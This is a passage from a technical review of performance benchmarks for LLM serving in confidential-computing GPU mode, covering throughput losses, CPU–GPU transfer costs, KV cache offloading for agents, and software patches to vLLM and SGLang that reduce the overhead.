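| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | 5,282 | 3,981 | 25% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture-of-experts | 5,583 | 4,040 | 28% | 8.8 |

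The 1.1% throughput loss in the first row was measured at only 1.19 requests per second, a load both servers could keep up with. When requests arrive at a fixed rate below a server's capacity, throughput depends almost entirely on that rate, so the small loss doesn't show that protecting GPT-OSS-120B adds little overhead. The result is good news for an operator with spare capacity, but an operator whose machines are full can't use it to work out how many more to buy.

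In the other rows, the server was busy throughout. The mixture-of-experts models lost about twice as large a share as the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Yin and Wang attribute this to more frequent small transfers between CPU and GPU in each step. The added times suggest that shorter steps are a simpler explanation. If the two Gemma models ran with the same number of requests, protection delayed both by almost the same amount, but this was a larger share of the mixture-of-experts model's steps, which were less than half as long.

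Some models slowed down more. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 36 to 41% of its throughput with 8,000-token prompts (1.56 to 1.69 times slower). GLM-4.7-Flash lost 23 to 59% (1.30 to 2.42 times slower), with the largest loss on a single request with speculative decoding, where the server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This technique speeds up ordinary servers but requires extra exchanges between CPU and GPU.

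Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential VMs, also found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU, from 21–26% to about 70% (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). Running vLLM without CUDA graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead.

Verma and Drean also varied prompt length. With eight simultaneous requests to Gemma 4 31B on a B300, and 128 tokens each for prompt and answer, protection reduced throughput from 569 to 444 tokens per second, or 22%. With 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers, it reduced throughput from 272 to 242 tokens per second, or 11%. Protection added about 4 milliseconds per output token in both tests, but the long prompts gave the GPU more to compute for each answer, so the delay was a smaller share of the total time.

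### When the server can no longer work ahead

Current serving programs use asynchronous scheduling to hide much of the CPU's work. The CPU prepares the next decode step while the GPU is still copying back the results of the current one. This depends on a copy call that returns immediately. In confidential mode, the call blocks the CPU, so the next step isn't ready when the GPU finishes.

Asad and Grunseid measured one model that cannot use asynchronous scheduling and one that does, both on a single B200 with SGLang, an open-source serving program. SGLang's asynchronous scheduler is called the overlap scheduler. SGLang disables it for partly recurrent models such as Nemotron-3-Super-120B, in which each step updates a state left by the previous step. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary dense model, ran with it on.

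| Model | Requests in progress | Mode off, tokens/s | Mode on, tokens/s | Throughput loss | Added per token, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, overlap off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| Nemotron, overlap off | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| Nemotron, overlap off | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 35% | 2.4 |
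| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% | 3.7 |

With 64 requests to Qwen3-8B, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, which is consistent with the GPU waiting for the CPU. Mean time to first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and time per output token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. For Nemotron, time to first token rose by only 2 to 8%.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole contrast to the overlap setting. That overstates it, because the two models also run at very different speeds. At 64 requests, an unprotected step took about 24 milliseconds for Nemotron and under 6 for Qwen3-8B. Nemotron's delay of 0.4 milliseconds would have cost Qwen3-8B about 7% of its throughput, so the faster model would have looked worse even with the same delay. Most of the 39% loss remains unexplained by speed, and lost overlap is the best available explanation for it. (Their summary says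 that this run did without CUDA graphs, while a later table says that it used them. The speed suggests that it did use them, since a similar model on vLLM took over 30 milliseconds per step without graphs.)

The evidence for the cause is less direct on vLLM. Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B on the B300 and found that 1,138 small copies, each of which first allocated new memory, accounted for 1.545 of the 1.561 seconds that protection added. But a profiler shows where the CPU spends its time, and a call that seems slow may be waiting for something else to finish. Determining whether those copies are the cause requires changing the software.

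### Large batches help less than expected

Nemotron's results were consistent with a fixed delay per step. The delay stayed at 0.4 milliseconds as larger batches made the steps longer, so the loss fell from 2.8% to 1.7%.

With asynchronous scheduling on, the delay grew with the number of requests. Qwen3-8B lost a larger share at 64 requests than at 16. In a separate series by Yin and Wang on the B300, Qwen3.6-27B lost 22% with 128 requests in progress and 17% with 512, although the time added to each token rose from about 8 to 17 milliseconds. If the added time had stayed at 8 milliseconds, the loss at 512 requests would have been around 8%.

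The CPU's work between tokens probably accounts for this growth. At every step it records a new token for each request, checks whether the answer is complete and prepares the next input, which takes longer with more requests. An unprotected server does most of this work while the GPU is busy, but when the copy call holds up the CPU, the work lengthens the step. Asad and Grunseid also conclude that lost overlap does not shrink with batch size, so their estimate that latency overhead falls toward 15% at production batch sizes applies only to the overhead of launching kernels.

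### Why faster GPUs can lose a larger share

Yin and Wang found that a workload that lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300. They explain that a faster GPU shortens the step but not the fixed delay, which is consistent with the formula for decode steps.

Speed may be only part of the explanation, though. Yin and Wang also served Qwen3.6-27B on an H200, where throughput fell from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second, or 11%. In a comparable run on the B300, it fell from 4,522 to 3,550, or 21%. If both servers had 128 requests in progress, protection added about 4.6 milliseconds per token on the H200 and 7.8 on the B300. With a delay of 4.6 milliseconds, the B300 would have lost about 14% of its throughput. The rest of its 21% loss comes from the longer delay, which the GPU's speed alone doesn't explain.

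Some of that delay may come from how the GPU handles commands. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode made a series of kernel launches take 3.5 times as long on a B300 and about twice as long on Hopper. However, they saw the main increase when they switched a Blackwell GPU to multi-GPU confidential mode, so a model on a single GPU may avoid much of it. The software could also be responsible, because Yin and Wang needed a newer version of vLLM for the B300 than for the RTX Pro 6000. They caution that their comparisons between platforms are not controlled.

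Software updates have also changed the baseline. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 tests used a version of vLLM from before asynchronous scheduling became the default, so there was less overlap between CPU and GPU work for confidential mode to disrupt. With newer software, the overhead still depends on model size. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

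### Power and memory

Confidential mode did not increase the GPU's power draw. With 64 requests, Asad and Grunseid measured 728 watts for Nemotron with the mode off and 712 watts with it on. For Qwen3-8B, power draw fell from 687 watts to 543 watts with the mode on because the GPU spent more time idle.

They conclude that energy use is unaffected or even lower. That holds for energy per hour, but energy per token matters more to an operator who has to produce a given number of tokens. For Nemotron, it barely changed, from about 0.28 joules with the mode off to 0.27 with it on. For Qwen3-8B, it rose 29%, from 0.062 to 0.080 joules, because the GPU still drew hundreds of watts while idle and produced far fewer tokens. These figures exclude the CPU, which does the encryption.

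Memory is a smaller concern. On a B200 in confidential mode, the driver reserves 700 MB regardless of workload, about 0.4% of the 183 GB that programs can use. This can slightly shrink the KV cache, because serving programs size it as a fraction of available memory.

### Comparing the tests

The studies differ in what they compared and how hard they loaded the server.

| Study | Machine | Unprotected baseline | Load |
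|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200 from a cloud provider | GPU mode switched off | One request, then as many as the server could handle |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 rented from Azure | A different, non-confidential machine type | A range of batch sizes |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 rented from Azure | The same model without the TEE | Batches of 1 to 128 |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 rented from Google Cloud | Same machine type, standard mode | Overload, then up to 100 requests in progress |
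| Schambach and colleagues | Their own H200 server | Ordinary VM, GPU mode off | Batches of 1 to 64 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 server on loan | Confidential mode off | One capped rate, otherwise a busy server |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 server, with control of the host | Ordinary VM on the same host and GPU | 16 to 64 requests in progress |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 servers | Confidential VM and GPU mode both off | Eight requests in the prompt-length test |

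Benchmarks on rented machines reflect what a customer would get, but they give the researcher less control. The ETH group had to compare two types of Azure machine, so differences between the hosts could account for part of a gap as small as 4%. Asad and Grunseid avoided that problem by doing paired runs on one host, so the small losses they found for Nemotron are more credible than similar losses measured across two rented machines.

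Few of the tests were repeated enough to support small differences. Verma and Drean generally ran each point once per mode, as Yin and Wang mostly did on the B300. In another part of their study, Asad and Grunseid found that single runs varied by about 2 percentage points. The choice of what to measure can affect results more than this variation does. Yin and Wang's figures for Qwen3.6-27B on the same B300 server range from 13% to 26% with default scheduling. They attribute this gap to start-up effects, since the 13% is an average over the whole benchmark and the 26% covers only the period after the server had warmed up. The higher figure is the better guide for a service that runs continuously.

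Many of the researchers work for companies with a stake in the results. Hang Yin, who co-wrote the 2024 Hopper study and the B300 study, works at Phala, which sells confidential GPU hosting, as do several of his co-authors. The Hopper study also had a co-author at the computing network io.net, a grant from io.net and the IOG Foundation, and hardware from the cloud provider Engage Stack. Supermicro, which sells servers, lent the machines for the Blackwell tests. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells attested inference. Asad and Grunseid, joined by Daniyal Khan as first author in a version from August 2026, work at Confidential.ai. The EnclaveX paper has co-authors at Scontain, whose SCONE software is part of the platform, and at the cloud provider STACKIT. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, which belongs to Mozilla. The ETH study received hardware and other support from Intel, whose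 processors it presents as an alternative to confidential GPUs for small models.

Phala's marketing describes the overhead more optimistically than the measurements do. Its product documentation cites the Hopper tests for the claim that confidential mode runs at "up to 99% efficiency". Its *Confidential LLMs* page puts the overhead on the H100 and H200 below 5%, although the company's researchers had measured 6.8% and 8.8% for the 8B model.

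However, a provider can have a commercial interest in reporting a large loss with stock software, because it makes the provider's own tuned version more attractive. Phala, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai also published some of the highest such losses, along with changes that remove much of them.

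## Experiments in which weights and caches move between CPU and GPU

In the single-GPU benchmarks, the weights and the KV cache stayed in GPU memory, so each decode step sent only a little data across the encrypted link. Some services also have to move gigabytes at a time, because a model is too large for the GPU, several models take turns on one GPU, a new server is loading its weights, or a server moves KV caches to CPU memory and later restores them. On recent GPUs, one protected context copies about 10 GB/s, compared with 55 GB/s without protection, so 60 GB takes about 6 seconds instead of 1.1. The effect on users depends on whether the GPU has other work to run during the copy.

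### Models too large for the GPU

Tan and colleagues measured the largest losses, with confidential mode cutting throughput by 82.8 to 88.2% across their tests with OPT-66B and a compressed 175B model. They ran OPT-66B, an older open model with 132 GB of weights, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Their serving program, FlexGen, keeps some of the model's layers in CPU memory and copies each one to the GPU when needed.

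The speed of the CPU-GPU link explains nearly all of this drop in throughput. FlexGen copied weights at up to 56 GB/s with confidential mode off and about 6 GB/s with it on. If copying speed limits throughput, throughput should fall by 1 − 6/56, or 89%.

An operator can avoid this loss by using a GPU with enough memory. OPT-66B would fit on one B200, which has 183 GB available to programs. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep all weights on the GPU, including the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The 88.2% loss is therefore a poor guide to the overhead in a typical service, but it rules out offloading weights to CPU memory, a common way to run large models on cheap hardware.

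### Encrypting data before the GPU needs it

Normally, the CPU starts encrypting a block of data only when the program requests a copy, and the GPU waits. PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, predicts which block will be copied next and encrypts it while the GPU is still working on the current one.

These copies are usually easy to predict. A model runs its layers in the same order for every token, so if layers 1, 3 and 4 are in CPU memory, the program loads them in the order 1, 3, 4, 1, 3, 4 and so on. For KV caches, the tested version of vLLM brought back the most recently removed request first. PipeLLM works without changes to the serving program, so it has to infer these patterns from the copy calls. It identifies weights and caches mainly by size, because their copies usually exceed 128 KB, while other copies are usually smaller than 8 KB.

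A wrong guess can force the CPU to encrypt data again, because the message counter requires the GPU to decrypt messages in numerical order. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C as messages 5, 6 and 7, but the program sends other data first. That data becomes message 5, so A, B and C must become messages 6, 7 and 8, and the CPU has to encrypt all three again.

PipeLLM reduces this risk by choosing slightly higher numbers than it predicts it will need. If the counter hasn't reached a block's number yet, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages to advance it. It can also reorder blocks that the program requested together if their order doesn't matter. If the counter has already passed a block's number, PipeLLM has to discard the encrypted copy. It also blocks writes to the original data, so any attempt to change the data triggers a fault, which signals that the encrypted copy is out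 of date.

| Test on the H100 | Loss in confidential mode | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B and OPT-175B, weights in CPU memory | 82.8–88.2% | Under 19.6% |
| OPT-30B, KV caches swapped | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |
| OPT-13B, KV caches swapped, longer chats | 15.3–23.6% | Under 8% |

Tan and colleagues describe the KV cache losses sometimes as lower throughput and sometimes as higher latency, but they plotted latency at different request rates. At low rates, protection added almost no latency because the caches fitted in GPU memory and the server rarely had to swap them.

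Much of the remaining loss comes from the CPU-GPU link, which reached only about 40 GB/s even when encryption no longer delayed the copies. Using more CPU threads without prediction was less effective. In one test with OPT-30B, ordinary confidential mode with four encryption and decryption threads was slower than PipeLLM with two.

In another test, PipeLLM was made to predict the wrong order every time, and its performance fell by only 8.3%. Dummy messages let it skip the wrong blocks, and most of the extra encryption ran while the GPU was doing other work. The test covered only one vLLM workload. Losses could be larger with FlexGen, which needs a steady stream of weights and leaves less time to recover from a wrong guess.

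The dummy messages could also let an attacker on the host tell when the server is swapping, and perhaps how often PipeLLM mispredicts. Tan and colleagues say the security implications are unclear. Storing the encrypted weights and sending the same ciphertext each time would avoid repeated encryption, but an attacker could then recognize repeated data and might be able to replay old messages. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could support safe ciphertext reuse in hardware.

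The KV cache results are also dated. According to *TokenCake* (2025), which presents a serving system for groups of agents, vLLM's V1 engine removed swapping to CPU memory and recomputes deleted caches instead. An operator who runs V1 without an added offloading feature would avoid the 33 to 53% loss but would spend time on recomputation.

### Several models on one GPU

A company that offers many rarely used models may not want to reserve a GPU for each. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested sharing one H100 among three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU held one model at a time, and requests for the others waited in queues until the scheduler swapped models. Each run lasted 20 minutes.

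Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41%. With protection, 50% of requests met a 40-second limit, compared with 70% without it. With a 60-second limit, the shares were 70% and 85%, and with an 80-second limit both exceeded 90%. The difference might not matter for processing invoices overnight, but even the unprotected server would be too slow for chat.

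Loading time caused the gap. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes, and unloading it took at most a hundredth of a second. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half of each run on inference, mostly because it was waiting for the next model to load.

Throughput was highest when the scheduler waited for large batches, but smaller batches sized according to recent demand and the time limit met that limit more often. Confidential mode makes this tradeoff harder because every swap takes longer.

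The experiment probably overstates the problem for a service with only three models of this size. Their weights add up to about 60 GB, so all three could have stayed in the H100's 80 GB of memory, with some room left for KV caches. The results are more relevant to a service with many more models than its GPUs can hold.

### Cold starts

Yin and Wang timed how long several loaders took to move GPT-OSS-120B's 59 GiB of weights onto a GPU. They ran the tests on both of their Blackwell machines, always with confidential mode on.

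| Loader | B300, seconds | RTX Pro 6000, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 | 287.4 |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| With a pool of eight GPU contexts | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| With the pool prepared in advance | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The pool uses separate contexts because they can copy in parallel. Each context copies part of the weights to the GPU, and the loader then moves them within GPU memory to where the serving program needs them. But creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, and destroying them took another 3.9. A version that created new contexts for each weight file took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. The fastest version creates the contexts before loading begins and destroys them in the background afterwards. Its time of 8.4 seconds therefore excludes some set-up work that a new server still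 has to do.

The two loaders that took 287 and 8.4 seconds both ran with confidential mode on. Yin and Wang describe this 34-fold difference as a slowdown caused by the encrypted link, but measuring what protection adds would require running the same loader with confidential mode off, and their loader comparison has no such run.

The link's bandwidth can account for only a small part of the 287 seconds. At 11.3 GB/s, the speed measured for one context on the B300, the weights would cross the link in about 5.6 seconds. The default loader averaged 0.22 GB/s, so it must have spent most of its time on something else, such as reading and preparing the files or making many small copies. Eight threads and fastsafetensors, neither of which is specific to confidential computing, together removed about 90% of the delay. The context pool then made loading about four times faster.

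The losses in the model-swapping study also depend on how long each load takes, so a better loader might have reduced them considerably.

Attestation is a negligible part of a cold start with a slow loader, but it would be noticeable with an 8-second load. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for attestation, and the Stanford prototype took 2 to 6 seconds. The server also has to boot its confidential VM. Yin and Wang timed only weight loading, so their figures don't show how much longer a complete cold start takes under protection.

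### Caches moved out and restored

KV caches can also outgrow GPU memory. Yin and Wang tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a workload that repeatedly moved cached prompts to CPU memory and then requested them again. Each request restored about 1.1 GiB. On the B300, confidential mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

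Lower bandwidth explains only part of the delay. Copying 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds at the B300's normal speed and 105 at its protected speed, a difference of 84 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 530 milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to competition between the restored data and the small copies that vLLM makes at every step, since both use the same secure channels. Changing one scheduling setting reduced the time to 413 milliseconds without making the link faster, which supports their explanation.

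Yin and Wang also reduced the amount of data moved. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM's offloading feature by default copied gigabytes of cache to CPU memory but brought only megabytes back, because no later request needed most of the data. They changed the rule so that the server offloads a block only after it has appeared at least twice. With confidential mode on, the amount copied out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

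If the 1,615 milliseconds come from the same workload that showed the 43% increase, the unprotected server took about 1,130 milliseconds with the default rule. The new rule would then save more time than protection adds, and would probably help an unprotected server too. However, the server must recompute any block that it deleted after a single use and later needs again, so the rule suits a service where most prompts never recur.

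### Whether agents cause this traffic

An AI agent alternates between generating text and calling tools, such as a web search or a command line. At each step, the model receives the whole conversation again along with the tool's result, so a stored KV cache saves a lot of computation. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A typical step reused about 119,000 tokens from the cache and added only 875 new ones.

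During a pause, the server can leave the cache on the GPU, move it to CPU memory, or delete it and recompute it later. Of these options, only moving the cache sends bulk data across the encrypted link. The NVIDIA blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) lists offloading caches to CPU memory and storage among the techniques that are especially important for agents.

Most tool calls are too short to justify moving the cache. The median call in TraceLab took 0.3 seconds. *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents, calculates that moving a 10.7 GB cache out and back takes about 860 milliseconds on an older, unprotected server with A100 GPUs. Typical file operations, database queries and code runs finish in 45 to 180 milliseconds. At 10 GB/s, the same round trip would take about 2.1 seconds, so confidential mode gives even more reason to leave the cache on the GPU.

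Pauses to wait for the user are much longer. In TraceLab, their median was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth exceeded 20 minutes. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports similar behavior in 35,037 sessions from a deployed coding agent, where most idle periods lasted between 1 and 10 minutes. The service deleted caches after five minutes, so 59.4% of sessions lost a cache at least once, and rebuilding caches accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost of all sessions. The service could have saved money by moving caches to CPU memory instead.

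The TraceLab logs show how long providers keep caches but not where. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, finds that the cached share of a step's input fell from 96% after pauses of less than a minute to 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. A cache kept for ten minutes could have been in GPU memory, CPU memory or storage, so the logs can't show how much data crossed the link between CPU and GPU.

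Whether moving a cache beats recomputing it depends on the link and on how fast the GPU can process the prompt again. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, express this as a simple condition. Moving the cache back is faster if

link speed > cache size per token × prefill speed in tokens per second

If the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, as in the public model Llama 2 70B, restoring it at 55 GB/s is faster than recomputing it unless the GPU can prefill more than about 168,000 tokens per second. At 10 GB/s, the threshold drops to about 30,000. By slowing transfers, protection makes recomputing more attractive, especially for models with fast prefill.

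For large models, restoring a cache over a protected link can still be much faster than recomputing it. In an example from *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B's cache for a 65,000-token document takes up 33 GB. An ordinary link restores it in about 0.5 seconds, and a protected link at 10 GB/s would take 3.3 seconds. The paper's estimate of 12.8 milliseconds to process 32 tokens implies that recomputing the cache for the whole document would take about 26 seconds. Asad and Grunseid's advice to avoid KV cache offloading in confidential mode is therefore too broad. It makes sense for short pauses, but after a long pause, recomputing the cache could keep the user waiting far longer than restoring it.

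Arya and colleagues also provide the best available estimate of total traffic. They analyzed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft 365 services and replayed a research agent's busiest hour, which had 176,007 calls, in a simulation. GPU memory could hold only a tenth of the caches the sessions needed, and the rest went to CPU memory, compressed to 4 bits per value. The simulated server fleet moved 1,026 TB in the hour, or 285 GB/s on average.

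The simulated caches had 4.7 TB of GPU memory, equivalent to the full memory of 59 H100s. Spread over that many GPUs, the traffic to and from the CPU would be about 4.8 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions, which a protected link could handle on average. Without the compression, the traffic would be four times as large, or nearly 10 GB/s each way if it were balanced, which is about the limit of one protected context. Real GPUs also have to store weights, so the caches would be spread over more GPUs, with less traffic on each, although bursts could still cause queues.

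Yin and Wang's rule would probably reduce this traffic less than it did in their test. An agent resends its earlier context at almost every step, so most blocks would soon have appeared twice, as the rule requires. It would be better for the server to predict the length of each pause and move a cache only when the predicted pause is long.

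## Tests of software changes that reduce the overhead

A server that keeps its weights and caches on the GPU avoids the slow bulk transfers but still loses time at every decode step. Benchmarks measure this loss but don't identify its cause, because confidential mode slows kernel launches and copies at the same time. A profiler can't identify the cause either, since a slow call may only be waiting for something else. Researchers therefore change one part of the software and rerun the same workload. If the suspected operation causes the delay, removing it should shorten the step by about the time the operation seemed to take.

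### Patches that made little difference

Yin and Wang tested a software change with vLLM on a B300, serving Qwen3.6-27B to 128 simultaneous requests. By profiling, they had traced nearly all of the slowdown to small copies that each allocated new memory first. vLLM makes six of these copies per decode step to send the GPU short lists of indices. At an extra 1.36 milliseconds each, they would add about 8.1 milliseconds to a step, close to the measured increase of 8.7 milliseconds (from 21.5 to 30.2).

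They then patched vLLM in several ways:

| Change to vLLM | Effect on time per output token |
|---|---|
| Combine two of the small copies into one | 1.0 ms shorter |
| Reuse memory instead of allocating it for each copy | 0.7 ms longer |
| Remove the extra stream and the waits between streams | 0.7 ms shorter |
| Reuse buffers and run everything on the default stream | 0.5 ms shorter |
| Record the whole decode step as one CUDA graph | Slightly longer |

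The second patch reused existing memory for copies. Such copies took only 31 microseconds in the profile, so the patch should have recovered most of the 8 milliseconds, but the step became slightly longer. Unless the patch missed most of the copies, allocation did not make them slow. More likely, the CPU was waiting inside the copy calls for earlier transfers to finish, and after the patch it waited somewhere else. Combining two copies saved nearly as much as the profile predicted for one copy, but a 1-millisecond difference between single runs is weak evidence.

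Yin and Wang's patches suggest that the delay comes from how vLLM schedules its work and mostly shows up in the small copies. Yin and Wang still present the copies as the root cause.

### Turning off asynchronous scheduling

Confidential mode removes most of the overlap that asynchronous scheduling, vLLM's default, is meant to provide. vLLM has a flag that turns asynchronous scheduling off, so that the CPU waits for the new tokens before it prepares the next step. Yin and Wang ran the same workload with both settings:

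| Confidential mode | Asynchronous scheduling | Tokens/s | Time per output token, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 4,522 | 23.64 |
| Off | Off | 4,153 | 26.56 |
| On | On (default) | 3,550 | 31.10 |
| On | Off | 4,104 | 26.92 |

Asynchronous scheduling saved 2.9 milliseconds per token on the unprotected server and cost 4.2 milliseconds on the protected one. Yin and Wang call this "policy inversion". The share of the loss that the flag recovers follows from the throughput figures:

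- gap between the default protected server and the best unprotected one: 4,522 − 3,550 = 972 tokens/s
- recovered by the flag: 4,104 − 3,550 = 554 tokens/s, or 57% of the gap
- still missing: 4,522 − 4,104 = 418 tokens/s, or 9.2% of the best unprotected throughput

Synchronous scheduling accounts for most of the 418 tokens per second lost. The unprotected server also loses 369 tokens per second when asynchronous scheduling is off. When both servers run synchronously, the difference between them is only 49 tokens per second, an overhead of 1.2%.

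The 1.2% figure isolates the effect of the hardware protection, but the relevant overhead for an operator deciding whether to adopt confidential mode is 9.2%, even with the flag, because that operator would leave asynchronous scheduling on without the protection.

The choice of baseline matters even more for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Yin and Wang report that the flag removes about 80% of the model's penalty, leaving a penalty of about 5%, again comparing two synchronous servers. The flag raised throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, while the unprotected server with default settings produced 5,282. Relative to that server, the flag recovers 24% of the gap and leaves a 19% loss.

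A second series of runs, on newly created VMs, also makes the 57% look less reliable. With 128 requests, the protected server produced 3,629 tokens per second by default and 3,856 with the flag, while the unprotected server produced 4,653, so the flag recovered only 22% of the gap. With 512 requests, the flag made no useful difference (5,026 tokens per second by default and 5,004 with the flag).

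On an H200, asynchronous scheduling raised unprotected throughput by 10%, from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second. With protection on, throughput was nearly the same with asynchronous scheduling (3,106) as without it (3,133). There is good evidence that asynchronous scheduling stops helping under protection, since the result holds on two generations of GPU and at several loads. Only the B300 tests showed it actively harming performance, and the size of the harm varied a lot between two series of single runs.

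The cause of the slowdown is also unclear. Yin and Wang attribute it to setting up extra streams and arbitrating between their transfers, but their patch that removed the extra stream saved only 0.7 of the roughly 4 milliseconds.

### Moving the wait to another thread

Turning off asynchronous scheduling stops the server from attempting an overlap that no longer works. A better fix would restore the overlap by making the copy call from a separate thread. The call would still block that thread, but the thread that prepares the next step could keep running.

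Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the call to a worker thread. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but another thread can run while one is blocked in a CUDA call. The main thread can therefore prepare and launch the next step while the worker waits for the tokens. The data still goes through the encrypted bounce buffer, so the patch leaves the protection unchanged.

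| Simultaneous requests | Protected, default | Protected, asynchronous scheduling off | Protected, worker thread | Unprotected, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 |
| 256 | – | 4,766 | 5,073 | – |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 |

(All figures are in tokens per second, on the B300.)

At 512 requests, the patch recovered about half of the throughput gap with the unprotected server, or 492 of 994 tokens per second. This brought the patched server to 92% of the unprotected server's throughput, a figure mislabelled in the paper's abstract as recovery of "up to 92%" of the gap. At 128 requests, the patch recovered 31% of the gap and left a throughput loss of 15%.

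Even so, the result at 512 requests is good evidence that the patch restores overlap. At that load, the protected server with the worker thread produced more tokens per second than an unprotected server with asynchronous scheduling off, which produced 5,226.

Yin and Wang had to return the B300 before they could repeat these runs, so they keep the result out of their main claims. They ported the idea to the H200, where it raised protected throughput by 6 to 7% at loads from 64 to 512 requests. A gain of that size over the default 3,106 tokens per second would cut the loss from 11% to between 5 and 6%, again closing about half of the gap. They expect that recovering the rest would require CUDA graphs that span several decode steps, or TDISP.

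### The patched SGLang server

NVIDIA made a similar change to SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. Asad and Grunseid tested it, along with two smaller changes, on a B200 using a modified branch of SGLang.

One of these concerns pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. Pinning normally makes copies faster. In confidential mode, the GPU can't fetch the data directly anyway, and Verma and Drean found that the usual advice is reversed on a B300:

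| Type of CPU memory | Mode off, GB/s | Mode on, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Ordinary | 19.2 | 15.0 |

They suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimized the pinned route for confidential mode, though they can't see inside the driver. The patched SGLang server no longer requests pinned memory, and TensorRT-LLM replaces some of it with ordinary memory. This saves little during decode, because each step moves only a few kilobytes. It could help more with loading weights. It also suggests that the 10 or 11 GB/s measured for one context is not a hard limit.

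The other change replaces the timer used by the autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that SGLang uses. The autotuner times several implementations of an operation and keeps the fastest for each input size. CUDA's timer is unreliable in confidential mode, so the autotuner could easily keep a slow implementation. The patched version reads a clock register on the GPU instead. Asad and Grunseid don't report how much this change contributes by itself.

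*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) compared vLLM and SGLang on AMD and Intel machines. In offline tests, protection reduced vLLM's throughput by 1 to 13% and SGLang's by 3 to 66%, often by more than 20%. Fusing kernels with PyTorch's compiler sped up both programs without protection, but SGLang's version, which combines static graphs with aggressive autotuning, made SGLang slower under protection. Bad timings might help explain that slowdown. Splitting long prompts into chunks also raised the overhead, because each chunk needs another round of encrypted communication.

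With all the patches in place, Asad and Grunseid served a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-72B on one B200. For 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers, the difference between protected and unprotected runs ranged from −0.2% to 0.6% at loads of 1 to 32 requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, all at 32 requests, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. Their headline figure of "under 1%" matches the first set of runs, but the median loss in the second set was higher.

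They compare this with the 34 to 39% loss on unpatched SGLang and describe the workload as the same, but the unpatched test used Qwen3-8B. The 72B model has nine times as many parameters, so its steps take longer and any fixed delay would be a smaller share of them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the change of model, but how much is unknown without an unpatched run of the 72B model.

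A less prominent result in the paper is better evidence: on a single GPU, the copy worker cut the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which Asad and Grunseid say matches the unprotected server. They don't name the model or the load, but the numbers are very close to those for Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, which took 8.28 milliseconds per token with protection and 5.48 without it. If this was the same model and load, the copy worker removed nearly all of the delay added by protection.

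Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with three serving programs (unpatched vLLM, patched SGLang and TensorRT-LLM) and compared each with its own unprotected baseline. Across their tests, protection added as little as 1% to the time per token with the adapted programs, and around 30% with vLLM on a busy server. The programs differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copy worker either, but it agrees with the B200 results. Their early patches to vLLM reduced Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments. If that reduction applied to the 22% throughput loss they measured with eight requests, a loss of about 13% would remain.

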